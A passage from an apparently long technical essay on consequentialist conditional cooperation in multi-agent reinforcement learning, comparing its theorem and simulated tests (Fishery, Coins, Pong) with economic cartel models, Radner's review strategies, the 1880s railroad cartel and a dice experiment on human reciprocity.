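| 0.50 | 1.50 | 3 | 4.00 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 3 | 4.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 4.80 | 3.80 |

The last three columns show the partner's long-run average. All of these figures are consistent with Defecting Doesn't Pay, because the agent's average ends at or above $T$ whenever the partner gains. But at high alpha they contradict two claims that Peysakhovich and Lerer make about the theorem. One is that CCC makes cooperation better than defection in any ergodic game. The other is that a CCC agent paired with a learner who finds the best response is sure of at least its mutual-defection rate. At an alpha of 0.9, the partner's best response leaves the agent with about 0.3 a round, although the agent could have secured 1 by always defecting.

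To avoid this, a designer has to keep $T$ above the agent's mutual-defection rate, $\rho_{DD}$, which requires

$$\alpha<\frac{\rho_{CC}-\rho_{DD}}{\rho_{CC}-\rho_{CD}}.$$

With the standard payoffs, the limit on alpha is 2/3, far above the 0.05 in the Fishery illustration, but it can be much lower in games where a cooperator loses heavily to a defector. If a cooperator lost 37 points a round to a defector instead of earning 0, the limit would be 2/40, so even an alpha of 0.05 would be too large. The agent can't detect this from its two batches of simulated games, because neither includes mutual defection. It could detect it with a third batch in which both players follow their selfish policies.

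### Comparing the two players' rewards

Peysakhovich and Lerer also discuss games that break the ergodicity assumption because an unknown condition affects both players' rewards for the whole game. Suppose a hidden factor multiplies every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agent still uses a $T$ of 2.85. If the factor is one-half, mutual cooperation pays 1.5 a round, which is below $T$, so the agent punishes a partner who has never defected. If the factor is 2, the partner can defect in half of all rounds and still leave the agent with an average of 3 a round, which is above $T$. The partner then earns an average of 8 a round, compared with 6 from mutual cooperation.

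The paper suggests that the agent could look at inequality instead, such as the ratio or difference between the two players' rewards. A ratio works well when a hidden factor multiplies both players' rewards, because the factor cancels out. A partner who defects in 5% of rounds earns about 1.09 times as much as a cooperating agent, whatever the factor. A difference would work better if the hidden condition added the same bonus to both players' rewards.

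Rules that compare rewards would also deal with some of the partners that the theorem leaves out. The mathematician Steve Smale proposed one for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 1980. As Plaskacz and Zwierzchowska (2017), in *Dynamical systems associated to the β-core in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, describe it, the player cooperates only while three conditions hold:

- The partner's average payoff is less than a small margin above the player's own.
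- The player's own average is at least the mutual-defection payoff.
- The partner's average is no higher than the mutual-cooperation payoff.

Smale proved that no partner can average more than the mutual-cooperation payoff against this player in the long run, and that the player averages at least the mutual-defection payoff. A partner who defects in 5% of rounds would average 3.10, and so would soon fail the third condition.

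CCC meets neither of the two standards Akin defines. Under the "Protection Condition", a partner can reach the cooperative payoff only if both players get exactly that payoff, but a partner of a CCC agent can get 3.10 and leave the agent with 2.85. Under the "Robustness Condition", two players who both use the rule must return to mutual cooperation whatever happened earlier, but two CCC agents can get stuck in mutual defection. Smale's rule avoids this deadlock because two players can't both be behind each other, so at least one always has a reason to cooperate. Their average payoffs move toward mutual cooperation from any starting point.

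Players who compare rewards also need to decide what division to aim for. Plaskacz and Zwierzchowska studied a version of Smale's rule in which each player picks its own target division. If both players pick targets that favor themselves, they end up close to mutual defection. An even split is an obvious target in a symmetric game, but in other games two willing cooperators could disagree on the target.

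The more basic difficulty is that the agent has to know what its partner earns. Akin acknowledges this problem with Smale's approach and suggests tracking how often each combination of actions has occurred, but an agent in Fishery can't see its partner's actions either. Morri and colleagues argue that giving agents access to each other's rewards is often unrealistic and already builds some cooperation into the game. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), each agent learns a model of its own rewards and applies it to what another agent observes. This could account for a hidden factor that affects both players equally, since the factor would also affect the agent's own rewards. But the agent needs a good idea of what its partner can see, and the main experiments used games in which everything was visible. In Fishery, an agent that could estimate its partner's catch would have little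 need to judge the partner by its own catch.

### Short games and destructive partners

Both parts of the theorem concern averages over an endless game, so they guarantee nothing about the first thousand steps. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that a CCC agent needs longer to detect exploitation when rewards are more random or when the game has a long mixing time, which is roughly how long its starting position matters.

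Randomness also makes the theorem's fixed threshold unreliable early in a game. In the earlier example with noisy rewards, an alpha of 0.05 gives a $T$ of 0.585, which is 0.015 below the cooperative average of 0.6. For about the first 4,400 steps, bad luck of two standard deviations is enough to bring the agent's average payoff down to $T$. If the rewards were twice as noisy, this would be true for nearly 18,000 steps. The practical threshold uses a percentile to prevent many of these early false alarms, but the theorem doesn't cover the percentile.

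The theorem also doesn't protect against a partner who wants to cause harm, as Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge. Defecting Doesn't Pay limits the partner's earnings, but that won't deter a partner who doesn't care about them. This hardly matters in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that defects always earns at least 1. But suppose two farmers play a version in which each can also give up a little of its payoff to burn the other's crops or to guard its own. Selfish farmers have no reason to burn crops, so they have no reason to guard them. A CCC agent that learned its selfish policy by training with a selfish partner would leave its crops unguarded even while punishing, and a destructive partner could burn them every round. The designer could instead train the punishment policy against a hostile opponent. The agent would then guard its crops, but the designer would have to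 check separately that this policy still made defection unprofitable for a selfish partner.

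## Cooperation from outcomes alone in economic theory and a real cartel

Economists were studying reciprocity based on noisy results decades before CCC, largely because of cartels. The members of a cartel agree to limit output to keep the price high, but each can earn more by secretly selling extra. This is a social dilemma for the firms, although their customers are better off when the firms defect. In the 1960s George Stigler argued that secret price cutting is the greatest threat to a cartel that faces no new competitors. A firm whose sales drop can't easily tell whether a rival cheated or demand fell.

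### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled firms that see the market price but not one another's output. The price falls when total output rises, and it also varies with random changes in demand that no firm observes directly. The firms agree on a *trigger price* and hold back output until the market price drops below it. For a fixed number of periods, each firm then produces its Cournot output, the amount that is best for it alone given what the others produce. After this price war, they all hold back again, whatever prices did in the meantime.

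Suppose each period counts *w* times as much as the one before. A firm expects a profit of $\pi_C$ per period while everyone holds back and a smaller profit, $\pi_N$, during a price war. Let *F* be the chance that the price falls below the trigger even though everyone has complied, and let collusion resume *T* periods after the price drop. The agreement is then worth

$$V=\frac{\pi_N}{1-w}+\frac{\pi_C-\pi_N}{1-w+(w-w^T)F}.$$

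The first term is what the firm would earn by competing forever. The second is the extra profit from collusion, which shrinks as price wars become more likely or longer. A firm that sells slightly more than agreed raises its current profit, but it also raises *F*. In equilibrium these two effects cancel out for every firm, so none gains by selling more.

No firm cheats in this equilibrium. Each can work out that its rivals are complying, so it knows that a low price came from weak demand. The firms start a price war anyway, because without that threat each would profit from cheating. Once the others stop limiting output, a firm has no reason to limit its own.

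Green and Porter give an example in which the weekly price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger and each price war lasts ten weeks. Collusion then lasts 40 weeks on average, so the firms spend a fifth of their time in price wars even though no one has cheated. They can reduce that time by restricting output a little less than a monopolist would. Cheating is then less tempting, so rarer or shorter price wars are enough to deter it.

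Earlier models had no such cost. In James Friedman's model, firms would respond to a suspicious price by competing forever after, but they face no uncertainty about demand, so the punishment never happens. In Green and Porter's model, recurring price wars are part of how a healthy cartel works, whereas policymakers had often taken them as a sign that a cartel was failing and needed no intervention.

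### Judging a long record

With a trigger price, a single bad period sets off punishment. Roy Radner instead studied *review strategies*, in which a player judges a partner by total output over many periods. A new review then starts from zero, but if the total fell too far short of what honest effort should produce, a period of punishment comes first.

In a simple example, two partners run a project that succeeds or fails each round. Each can work or shirk, and their expected payoffs are those of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma: 3 each if both work, 5 for a lone shirker, and 1 each if both shirk. The project fails 10% of the time if both work and 40% if one shirks (both rates are invented). The partners see only whether the project succeeded.

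| Length of review | Failures expected if both work | Extra failures allowed | Share of rounds one partner can shirk before using up the allowance, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 10 | 10 | 33% |
| 10,000 rounds | 1,000 | 100 | 3.3% |

Honest partners fail each of the two reviews less than once in a thousand times. But the longer review leaves a tenth as much room for shirking, because luck partly cancels out over many rounds while steady shirking adds up. With long enough reviews, the partners can get as close to full cooperation as they like.

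This works if the partners care only about their long-run average payoffs, since it then doesn't matter how long a punishment takes. Radner (1986), in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, proved that such partners can sustain efficient cooperation in equilibrium even if they observe only the joint results of their actions.

CCC resembles a review strategy more than a trigger price, because it is also based on a total. The main difference is that CCC never starts a new review, so unused slack accumulates for as long as the game lasts. Under a review strategy, a partner can't carry unused slack from one review into the next.

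### What impatience costs

A review of 10,000 rounds won't deter a partner for whom each round counts 1% less than the one before, because a punishment that far away barely matters to them today. Shorter reviews bring back either the leniency or the false alarms. Greater patience does not always remove the loss. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) presents a game in which every equilibrium falls short of full efficiency by at least some fixed amount, however slightly the players discount the future. With no discounting, the players can reach any efficient payoffs that improve on the one-period equilibrium.

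The two-partner project, though simpler than their game, shows how a loss can persist. Shirking gains a partner 2 points and raises the chance of failure by 30 percentage points. To deter it, each failure must reduce that partner's later payoffs by at least 2/0.3, or about 6.7 points. But honest partners also fail in one round out of ten, so the deterrent lowers each partner's average payoff by 0.67 points a round, from 3 to 2.33.

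More patience doesn't change this figure. Very patient partners need about five rounds of mutual shirking as punishment after each failure. They work for ten rounds on average and then shirk for five, so their average payoff per round is (10 × 3 + 5 × 1)/15 = 2.33. Less patient partners need a longer punishment for the same deterrent. Partners who don't discount at all avoid the problem because a gain of 2 points in one round has no effect on a long-run average, so no single round needs its own deterrent.

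The calculation assumes that both partners suffer after a failure, because neither can tell who caused it. If one partner was more likely to have caused certain kinds of failure, the partners could shift rewards from the likely shirker to the other instead of destroying those rewards. Economists later proved that patient players can get close to full efficiency when the public results are informative enough to distinguish one player's deviations from another's.

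A CCC agent in a two-player game has an advantage here because it knows which policy it has followed, so a low total must be due to either its partner or bad luck. A partner that apologizes also transfers reward instead of destroying it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a round of apology gives the two players a combined 5 points, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection.

Discounting still matters for CCC, whose theorem, like Radner's, concerns long-run averages. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that a learner that discounts the future only slightly has the same best policy as one that doesn't discount, so they can train their agents with ordinary discounted methods. This equivalence applies to one learner in a fixed environment, and the partnership example proves that it doesn't extend to what two players can sustain together.

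An agent facing a stranger also doesn't know how patient the stranger is. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies what happens when equilibria must be robust to the discount rate. This requirement becomes more restrictive as players' information about one another gets worse, and is most restrictive when each player has only private signals, as in Fishery.

### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

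Green and Porter suggested that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their model. The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of railroads that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the East Coast, at a time when cartels were still legal. It began with three members and later had as many as five. Its organizer, Albert Fink, announced an official rate every week. He also hired people to count the cars leaving Chicago, so the members knew how much each of them was shipping, but not whether a rival was secretly charging less than the official rate. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, firms see the price but not how much their rivals produce.

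Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether the cartel switched between collusion and price wars. The data cover 328 weeks, from January 1880 to April 1886, and include the official rate, the total grain shipped and whether the Great Lakes were open to ships.

A low rate might reflect weak demand or low costs instead of a price war, so Porter estimated demand and pricing together. Ice on the lakes closed a cheaper route every winter, which raised demand for rail for reasons unrelated to the railroads' behavior and so helped him estimate how they set rates. Price wars helped him estimate demand, because they changed the rate without changing how much grain shippers wanted to send at a given rate. Porter ran the analysis once using press reports of price wars, and again inferring the state of the cartel from rates and shipments.

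The results rejected the hypothesis of no switching between collusion and price wars. In a 2022 lecture on the study, Ellison gave average rates of 28 cents per 100 pounds in collusive weeks and 16 cents in price wars. In one case the official rate dropped from 35 cents to 16 within a week, which is hard to explain by a change in the cost of running trains. The model also fitted the data much better with the inferred states than with the press reports, though partly because the rates themselves were used to infer which weeks were price wars.

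Porter estimated that a 1% increase in the rate reduced shipments by only about 0.8%. A cartel in that position could charge more, carry less grain and still take in more money, so it is unclear why it didn't set higher rates.

Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-analyzed the same data with two main changes. Unusual demand in one week could carry over into the next, and the chance of a price war could depend on whether one was already under way. The table compares the results, using figures from Ellison's lecture and its slides, *Dynamic Competition*.

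| | Porter | Ellison |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in shipments when the rate rises by 1% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Pricing in collusive weeks (0 = at cost, 1 = full monopoly) | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| State of the cartel | Drawn separately each week | Depends on the week before |
| Causes of price wars | Not tested | Weak evidence for two triggers |

Both pricing figures assume that the railroads charged no more than their costs during price wars. Porter's estimates imply that the members cooperated only partially, while Ellison's imply that they acted almost as a single monopolist. The larger response to rates also removes the puzzle.

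Ellison's estimates confirm that price wars came in long stretches. A collusive week was followed by another about 97% of the time, and a week of price war was followed by collusion only about 7% of the time. These figures imply that periods of collusion lasted about 38 weeks on average and price wars about 14.

The evidence on what started the price wars is weaker. An unusually large market share for one railroad made a price war somewhat more likely, and so did a surprise in total demand (a fall according to Ellison's slides, a rise according to the lecture). Both effects were only marginally significant, and there were at most 11 price wars. The effects were also too small to deter cheating. In Ellison's rough illustration, a railroad that cheated might gain 10% in market share while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percent.

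Ellison offers two explanations. Fink may have been too slow to start price wars, in which case the members had reason to cheat and probably did. There are some signs of cheating in weeks when shipments were suspiciously high for the official rate. Alternatively, Fink may have used a stronger trigger that the data don't capture. The first explanation conflicts with Green and Porter's equilibrium, in which nobody cheats. Ellison concludes that the estimates give their theory "some support".

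Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, added weekly grain prices from Chicago and New York. They found that the cartel tended to break down after New York grain prices departed from futures-market predictions, and that unusual market shares did not explain the breakdowns. This fits the idea that outside shocks set off punishment, but it doesn't establish that no railroad cheated, because secret discounts don't appear in the official rates.

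### From an equilibrium to one agent's rule

CCC faces the same basic trade-off as these economic models. An agent that punishes bad results will sometimes punish bad luck, and waiting for better evidence helps only if the partner cares enough about the distant future. Under a trigger price, false alarms continue forever at a steady rate, whereas under the CCC theorem they eventually stop if the partner always cooperates. The drawback is that a partner can keep defecting within the slack.

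The thresholds also serve different purposes in the two approaches. Green and Porter's firms choose a trigger price and a length of punishment that make cheating unprofitable. Peysakhovich and Lerer choose the percentile and alpha to balance false alarms against missed defections, without considering the partner's temptation to defect. If Ellison's first explanation is right, Fink also gave too little weight to the temptation to cheat when he set his triggers.

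Green and Porter's firms all see the same price, so they begin and end each price war together. In Fishery, each of the two CCC agents sees only its own catch, so one may start punishing while the other is still cooperating. The second agent then can't tell whether its partner is greedy or is punishing it for bad luck.

In equilibrium, however, a firm must find it worthwhile to join a price war that it knows is undeserved. CCC does not require punishment to be worthwhile for the agent, which simply punishes when it is programmed to.

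Green and Porter's firms and CCC agents differ most in what they know. Green and Porter assume a stable industry in which firms know one another's costs and the distribution of demand, so they can calculate the right trigger price. (Economists have dropped this assumption in aspiration models, where players adjust their target payoff through experience.) A CCC agent has to estimate its threshold from trained policies and a limited number of simulated games. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, warns that a result valid for planning with a known model may not be usable by an agent that has to learn from samples. An error in the estimated threshold makes a CCC agent too strict or too lenient.

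## Tests in simulated games, with steady and with risky rewards

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested CCC in four simulated games, estimating its thresholds from rollouts each time. CCC did well in Fishery, a coin-collecting game and an altered version of Pong, where a partner's defection soon lowers the agent's reward. In a riskier version of Pong, defection usually has no effect on the agent's reward but occasionally lowers it a great deal. Defectors could exploit CCC for much of that game.

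### Three scores

Peysakhovich and Lerer compared strategies using three scores from their companion paper on amTFT. A "pure" cooperator or defector follows its cooperative or selfish policy for the whole game.

- **SelfMatch** is what a strategy earns with a copy of itself.
- **Safety** is what the strategy earns against a pure defector, minus what a pure defector would earn in its place. A score of zero means that the strategy does as well as defecting from the start, and a negative score means that the defector exploits it to some extent.
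- **IncentC** is what a partner earns by always cooperating with the strategy, minus what it earns by always defecting. If the score is positive, cooperating pays the partner better than defecting.

For example, these are the scores in a Prisoner's Dilemma of ten rounds with the standard payoffs:

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | −10 | −20 |
| Always defect | 10 | 0 | −10 |
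| Tit-for-tat | 30 | −1 | 16 |

Tit-for-tat loses 1 point to a defector in the first round and nothing after that. A CCC agent with a threshold of 2.5 points a round gets the same scores as tit-for-tat, as long as it cooperates in the first round. The two rules differ against a partner who cooperates for a while and then starts defecting, but none of the scores involves such a partner. IncentC compares only constant cooperation with constant defection, so a strategy can score high even if a partner would earn more by defecting now and then.

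### Fishery

Fishery is the only one of the four games in which the agent can't see what its partner does. Players catch a fish by walking over it. Take one fish from each side of the lake, worth 1 if eaten young and 3 once mature, and suppose that players never miss a fish they want. The game then has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the agent's payoff first:

| | Partner lets its young fish go | Partner eats its young fish |
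|---|---|---|
| **Agent lets its young fish go** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent eats its young fish** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A perfectly greedy partner therefore cuts a cooperator's income to zero, about as clear a signal as CCC could get. If fish appear independently at random and the partner cooperates, an agent that should have received five mature fish on average has less than a 1% chance of having received none. In the actual game, greedy partners miss some young fish, so the signal is weaker.

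Hidden information caused more trouble in training than in play. A cooperator needs to see only its own half of the lake, because it should leave young fish alone and catch mature ones whatever is happening on the far side, and a policy without memory can do that. But the training methods that failed in Fishery also have to predict the remaining joint reward, which depends on fish the agent can't see.

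Suppose there is a single young fish in view. If the agent eats it, the joint reward is 1 now and nothing later, and if the agent lets it go, the joint reward is nothing now and 3 later, when the partner catches it. In both cases the agent soon sees the same empty water, so a network without memory has to predict the same future reward for both. If it predicts 1.5, the average of 0 and 3, eating the fish appears to be worth 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and letting it go 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. Any other prediction would also add the same amount to both options, so eating always looks better by 1.

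The policy gradient method that worked in Fishery uses the rewards that actually followed, 1 and 3, so it favors letting the fish go. It compares each game with the average of the other games in the same training batch. This method is noisier because it credits or blames an action for everything that happens after it.

This explanation applies to methods that substitute a prediction for later rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer report that training also failed when they used a network's prediction only as a baseline, a number subtracted from the actual rewards. In theory, a bad baseline of that kind can slow learning but doesn't favor the wrong action, so hidden information may not fully explain the failures.

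Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents with selfish and cooperative rewards. The selfish agents tried to eat every fish, while the cooperative ones left the young fish for their partners. In 22 match-ups with pure cooperators and pure defectors, CCC agents kept cooperating with the cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. Peysakhovich and Lerer then drew policies at random from the trained pool for a tournament of 1,000-step games, in which agents met only opponents they had never trained with. CCC agents did well with each other, were hard to exploit, and gave their partners a reason to cooperate.

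These are good results in the kind of game CCC was designed for. But in Fishery CCC was compared only with pure cooperation and pure defection, and a conditional strategy should beat both on the three scores taken together. It couldn't be compared with amTFT there, because amTFT requires the partner's actions to be observable.

### Coins and how amTFT works

In Coins, two players, Red and Blue, move around an 8-by-8 grid where red and blue coins appear at random. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but picking up a coin of the other player's color also makes the other player lose 2 points. Cooperators collect only their own color, while selfish players collect both. Both players can see the whole board, so an agent that judges its partner's actions can play this game too.

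An amTFT agent, as Lerer and Peysakhovich designed it, judges its partner as follows:

1. After each of the partner's actions, the agent compares it with what the cooperative policy would have done in the partner's position.
2. If the two differ, the agent predicts the partner's future reward after each of them, assuming that both players cooperate from then on. The difference is the partner's gain from deviating,
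$$d_t=Q(s_t,a_t)-Q(s_t,a^C_t),$$
where $s_t$ is the state of the game, $a_t$ is what the partner did, $a^C_t$ is the cooperative action, and $Q$ is the partner's predicted total reward.
3. The agent adds this gain to a running debit.
4. When the debit exceeds a threshold, the agent plays its selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner as much as it gained.
5. The agent then cancels the debit and goes back to cooperating.

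Suppose a player in Coins earns 0.1 points a step when both cooperate (an invented figure). When both are selfish, each takes about half of the coins of each color. A player then gains 1 point for every coin it picks up and loses an average of 1 point for every coin its partner picks up, so it earns roughly nothing. If Blue steals a red coin, its predicted gain is about 1 point. Over ten steps, Blue earns about 1 point less under mutual selfishness than under cooperation, so ten steps of punishment cancel the debit.

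An amTFT agent playing Red would stop punishing at that point, even though it lost 2 points to the theft, because it bases its punishment on what the partner gained. A CCC agent responds to its own losses, so its partner would have to make up the shortfall before cooperation could resume.

To judge actions this way, an amTFT agent needs good predictions for every action its partner might take. It can get them from a neural network, which is hard to train well, or by simulating the rest of the game many times from the current position, which takes a lot of computation. CCC also relies on simulated games, but a designer can run those in advance because they don't depend on what the partner has just done.

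For Coins, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained ten copies of each type of policy over 100,000 games. CCC agents cooperated with cooperators and with each other, and avoided exploitation by defectors. Peysakhovich and Lerer judged CCC as effective in this game as amTFT and a method that learns reciprocity during training. They used a larger board than in the companion paper, so the payoffs in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

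### Pong with steady rewards

The Pong Player's Dilemma is the Atari game Pong with different rewards. When a player scores, that player gains 1 point and the other loses 2. Every score lowers the joint total by 1, so the two players do best together by hitting the ball back and forth forever. Cooperative policies learn to do this, while selfish ones play to win every rally.

Peysakhovich and Lerer reused the 18 pairs of agents from the amTFT paper so that CCC and amTFT switched between the same cooperative and selfish policies. The table gives the scores for this game and the risky version.

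| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC | SelfMatch (risky) | Safety (risky) | IncentC (risky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperation | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Pure defection | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

The scores are easier to interpret when converted back into payoffs. In the steady version, two defectors lose 5.9 points each. A pure cooperator playing a defector loses 24.3 points (5.9 + 18.4), while the defector gains 12.3. The defector therefore scores about a dozen times in a game and concedes almost nothing.

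The same defector does much worse against CCC. The CCC agent loses 10.5 points, and the defector loses 3.3 if we assume that a pure cooperator breaks even with CCC, as two CCC agents do with each other. These payoffs imply that the defector scores about eight times and concedes about six, compared with about six each when both players defect from the start. The defector therefore scores roughly two extra times before and between punishments, which isn't enough to make defecting worthwhile.

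CCC did slightly better than amTFT on all three scores, but only the difference in SelfMatch looks meaningful. Two CCC agents kept the ball in play. Two amTFT agents lost 1.6 points each, more than a quarter of what they would have lost by defecting throughout, presumably because they mistook some of each other's moves for defections.

The differences of 0.6 in Safety and 0.7 in IncentC are too small to rank the two rules. The amTFT paper gives scores of −2, −1 and 2.5 for amTFT in the same game with the same 18 pairs, so amTFT's Safety score differs by about 4 points between the two papers. The payoffs in the amTFT paper's appendix imply a Safety score of about −4, which is closer to the later paper's figure. The results do support the claim that, when defection does immediate and regular damage, CCC can match a rule that predicts the effects of each action, and with less computation.

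### Pong with risky rewards

In the risky version, a player who scores still gains 1 point. The other player loses 2/*p* points with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Peysakhovich and Lerer set *p* to 0.1, so the other player loses 20 points one time in ten, and the average loss is still 2. They used the policies from the steady version without retraining them. The games lasted 1,000 steps.

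CCC's scores for Safety and IncentC fell sharply. Its IncentC of −5.7 means that a partner now earned more by defecting than by cooperating, the opposite of the rule's purpose. Two CCC agents playing each other still cooperated almost perfectly.

The reason is that the agent's total doesn't change until it suffers its first loss. A defector scores about 12 times in 1,000 steps against a cooperator, or once every 80 steps or so. The chance that the agent has lost nothing after conceding *n* points is 0.9 to the power *n*:

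| Points conceded | Approximate step | Chance of no loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90% |
| 6 | 500 | 53% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 28% |
| 29 | 2,400 | 5% |

In more than a quarter of games, a defector can score all 12 points without causing the agent a loss. The agent's total is then zero, as it would be after a game between two cooperators, so no threshold can separate the two cases, whatever the percentile or alpha. On average, the first loss comes with the tenth conceded point, after about 800 steps. For other values of *p*, the average is roughly 80/*p* steps.

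A rough calculation from these figures comes close to the published scores. It assumes that the agent cooperates until its first loss and then defects for the rest of the game, because a loss of 20 is so large that the agent has almost no chance of making it up within 1,000 steps. The defector scores an average of 7.2 times before the agent responds or the game ends, a period that takes up about 60% of the game. The agent loses an average of 14.4 points from those scores. For the remaining 40%, both players defect and lose about 2.3 points each.

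| Against a pure defector | Rough calculation | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| CCC's payoff | −16.7 | −18.0 |
| Safety | −10.9 | −12.2 |
| IncentC | −4.8 | −5.7 |

The delay therefore accounts for most of the damage. The same method is less accurate for the steady version. If the agent responded to the first conceded point, its Safety score should be about −1.5, but the actual score is −4.6. Part of the difference may come from the agent cooperating again too soon. After losing 2 points, an agent that scores twice in a row returns to zero and starts to cooperate, even though the defector hasn't changed.

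By the same calculation, constant defection against CCC stops being advantageous once a risky game lasts around 2,400 steps, because the defector spends more of a longer game being punished.

The expected gain from each action is the same in both versions, so amTFT should behave much the same in both, and its IncentC did stay at about 2.5. But in the risky game, two amTFT agents cooperated poorly with each other. Each lost 3.6 points, more than 60% of the loss from mutual defection. Peysakhovich and Lerer mention that amTFT needs larger batches of simulated games when losses are random. If the batches were too small, poor estimates could have led the agents to punish each other by mistake.

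In the risky game, the better rule depends on the partners. A CCC agent earns −0.2 with a copy of itself and −18.0 against a pure defector, while an amTFT agent earns −3.6 and −8.9. If every partner is one of these two types, CCC does better on average when fewer than about 27% of partners are defectors. This threshold assumes a fixed mix of partners, but if partners can choose how to play, CCC gives them a reason to defect.

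The scores with risky rewards are all uncertain, and the tables don't give margins of error. A cooperator who concedes 12 points has a total that varies from game to game with a standard deviation of about 21 points, so even an average over 100 games could easily be off by 2 points. Pure cooperation has the same expected payoffs in both versions, yet its Safety score went from −18.4 to −23.6, probably by chance. The improvement in amTFT's Safety score, from −5.2 to −3.1, is smaller than that and may also be chance. CCC's scores fell by more, 7.6 for Safety and 9.0 for IncentC, and by about as much as expected from the delay, so this result is easier to believe.

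A CCC agent playing risky Pong also ignores useful evidence, because the screen shows the ball going past its paddle whether or not a loss follows. An agent that counted a loss of 2 points for every score against it, instead of the actual loss, would detect a defector as fast as in the steady version. But the designer would have to know in advance which events matter and the average loss from each, and CCC was meant to work without that kind of knowledge. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that good agents will have to combine evidence from outcomes with evidence from actions.

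### Partners and games that the tests left out

None of the partners in these tests had learned to play against CCC. They were pure cooperators, agents following a conditional rule, or pure defectors, which defect openly. A partner trained against a fixed CCC agent might learn to defect just within the slack, perhaps by occasionally eating a young fish. It might also find weaknesses in the trained policies that the theorem assumes do not exist. Lerer and Peysakhovich did train a new learner against a fixed amTFT agent in Coins, though the same attempt failed in Pong. A similar experiment with CCC would be a much harder test than the tournaments.

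The partners also came from the same training procedure as the agent. They hadn't trained with the agent, but they had the same type of network, the same rewards and the same idea of cooperation, which was to maximize the sum of both players' points. In these symmetric games, players who share that idea have little to disagree about.

Disagreements do arise in other games. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a repeated game in which two players earn nothing unless they choose the same option. One option pays 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, and the other pays 2 to each. The first option gives the larger total and the second is more equal, so two well-meaning designers could train their agents to aim for different options.

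Stastny and colleagues tested a version of amTFT that can aim for any such standard. Agents trained to different standards cooperated much less well with each other. In a variant of Coins with the same kind of conflict, an amTFT agent punished some of its partner's moves as defections, although the partner was following a different impartial standard. A CCC agent would probably make the same mistake if its partner's standard gave it a payoff below its benchmark.

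All four games had two players. With three fishers on a lake, the agent couldn't tell from a low catch which of the others was greedy, and switching to its selfish policy would hurt both. The cooperative partner would then see its catch fall and might start to punish too. Peysakhovich and Lerer define CCC only for two players, so the tests don't show how quickly cooperation would break down in a larger group.

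No one seems to have published a replication of the CCC experiments, although researchers still cite the rule, as in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026). The closest thing is another part of the study by Stastny and colleagues, who trained their version of amTFT in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in ordinary Coins. When they paired agents from separate training runs, the agents generally cooperated. This supports the method amTFT shares with CCC, training a cooperative policy and a selfish one and switching between them. It doesn't test a threshold on the agent's own rewards, and the amTFT agents had to know their partners' rewards both in training and in play.

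## Do people reciprocate results or intentions?

Every partner in the CCC tests was another program, so Peysakhovich and Lerer cite the dice game described earlier as evidence about people. They write that people combine results and intentions, but often rely on results much more than is "optimal". The dice experiment found a strong response to results, but other experiments found that intentions matter more, especially when people play the same partner many times.

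### One roll of the dice

In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided $10 with another, the responder, by rolling one of three dice. (Peysakhovich and Lerer describe two dice, which fits a later version of the game.) With the selfish die, a roll of 1 to 4 gave the roller all the money, a 5 split it evenly, and a 6 gave it all to the responder. The second die usually split the money evenly, and the third usually gave it all to the responder. The responder could then raise or lower the roller's payoff by up to $9 at no cost.

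Responders chose in advance how they would respond to each of the nine combinations of die and result. This gave Cushman and colleagues data on rare events, such as a selfish result from the generous die. The experimenters carried out the responses in only one game in ten, so that a roller who picked the fair die would seem kind and not just afraid of punishment. Thirty pairs played this game, and another 60 pairs played two comparison versions.

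Eleven of the 30 responders reacted only to the result, 14 reacted to both the result and the roller's choice of die, and none reacted only to the choice of die. The other five always gave the full $9. On average, responders gave $4.29 less after a selfish result than after a fair one, but only $1.47 less when the roller chose the selfish die instead of the fair die. They gave the roller $2.54 more after a generous result, but choosing the generous die over the fair one made no clear difference.

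In one version, the roller had to use a die that made all three results equally likely. Responders still gave $2.17 less after a selfish result than after a fair one. They had no reason to blame the roller, so Cushman and colleagues attribute this gap to a wish to even out the payoffs. The other $2.12 of the $4.29 gap appeared only when the roller had chosen the die, apparently because responders held rollers responsible for bad luck that followed from a choice.

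Only this second half resembles CCC, because a CCC agent isn't trying to even out payoffs.

### When intentions counted for more

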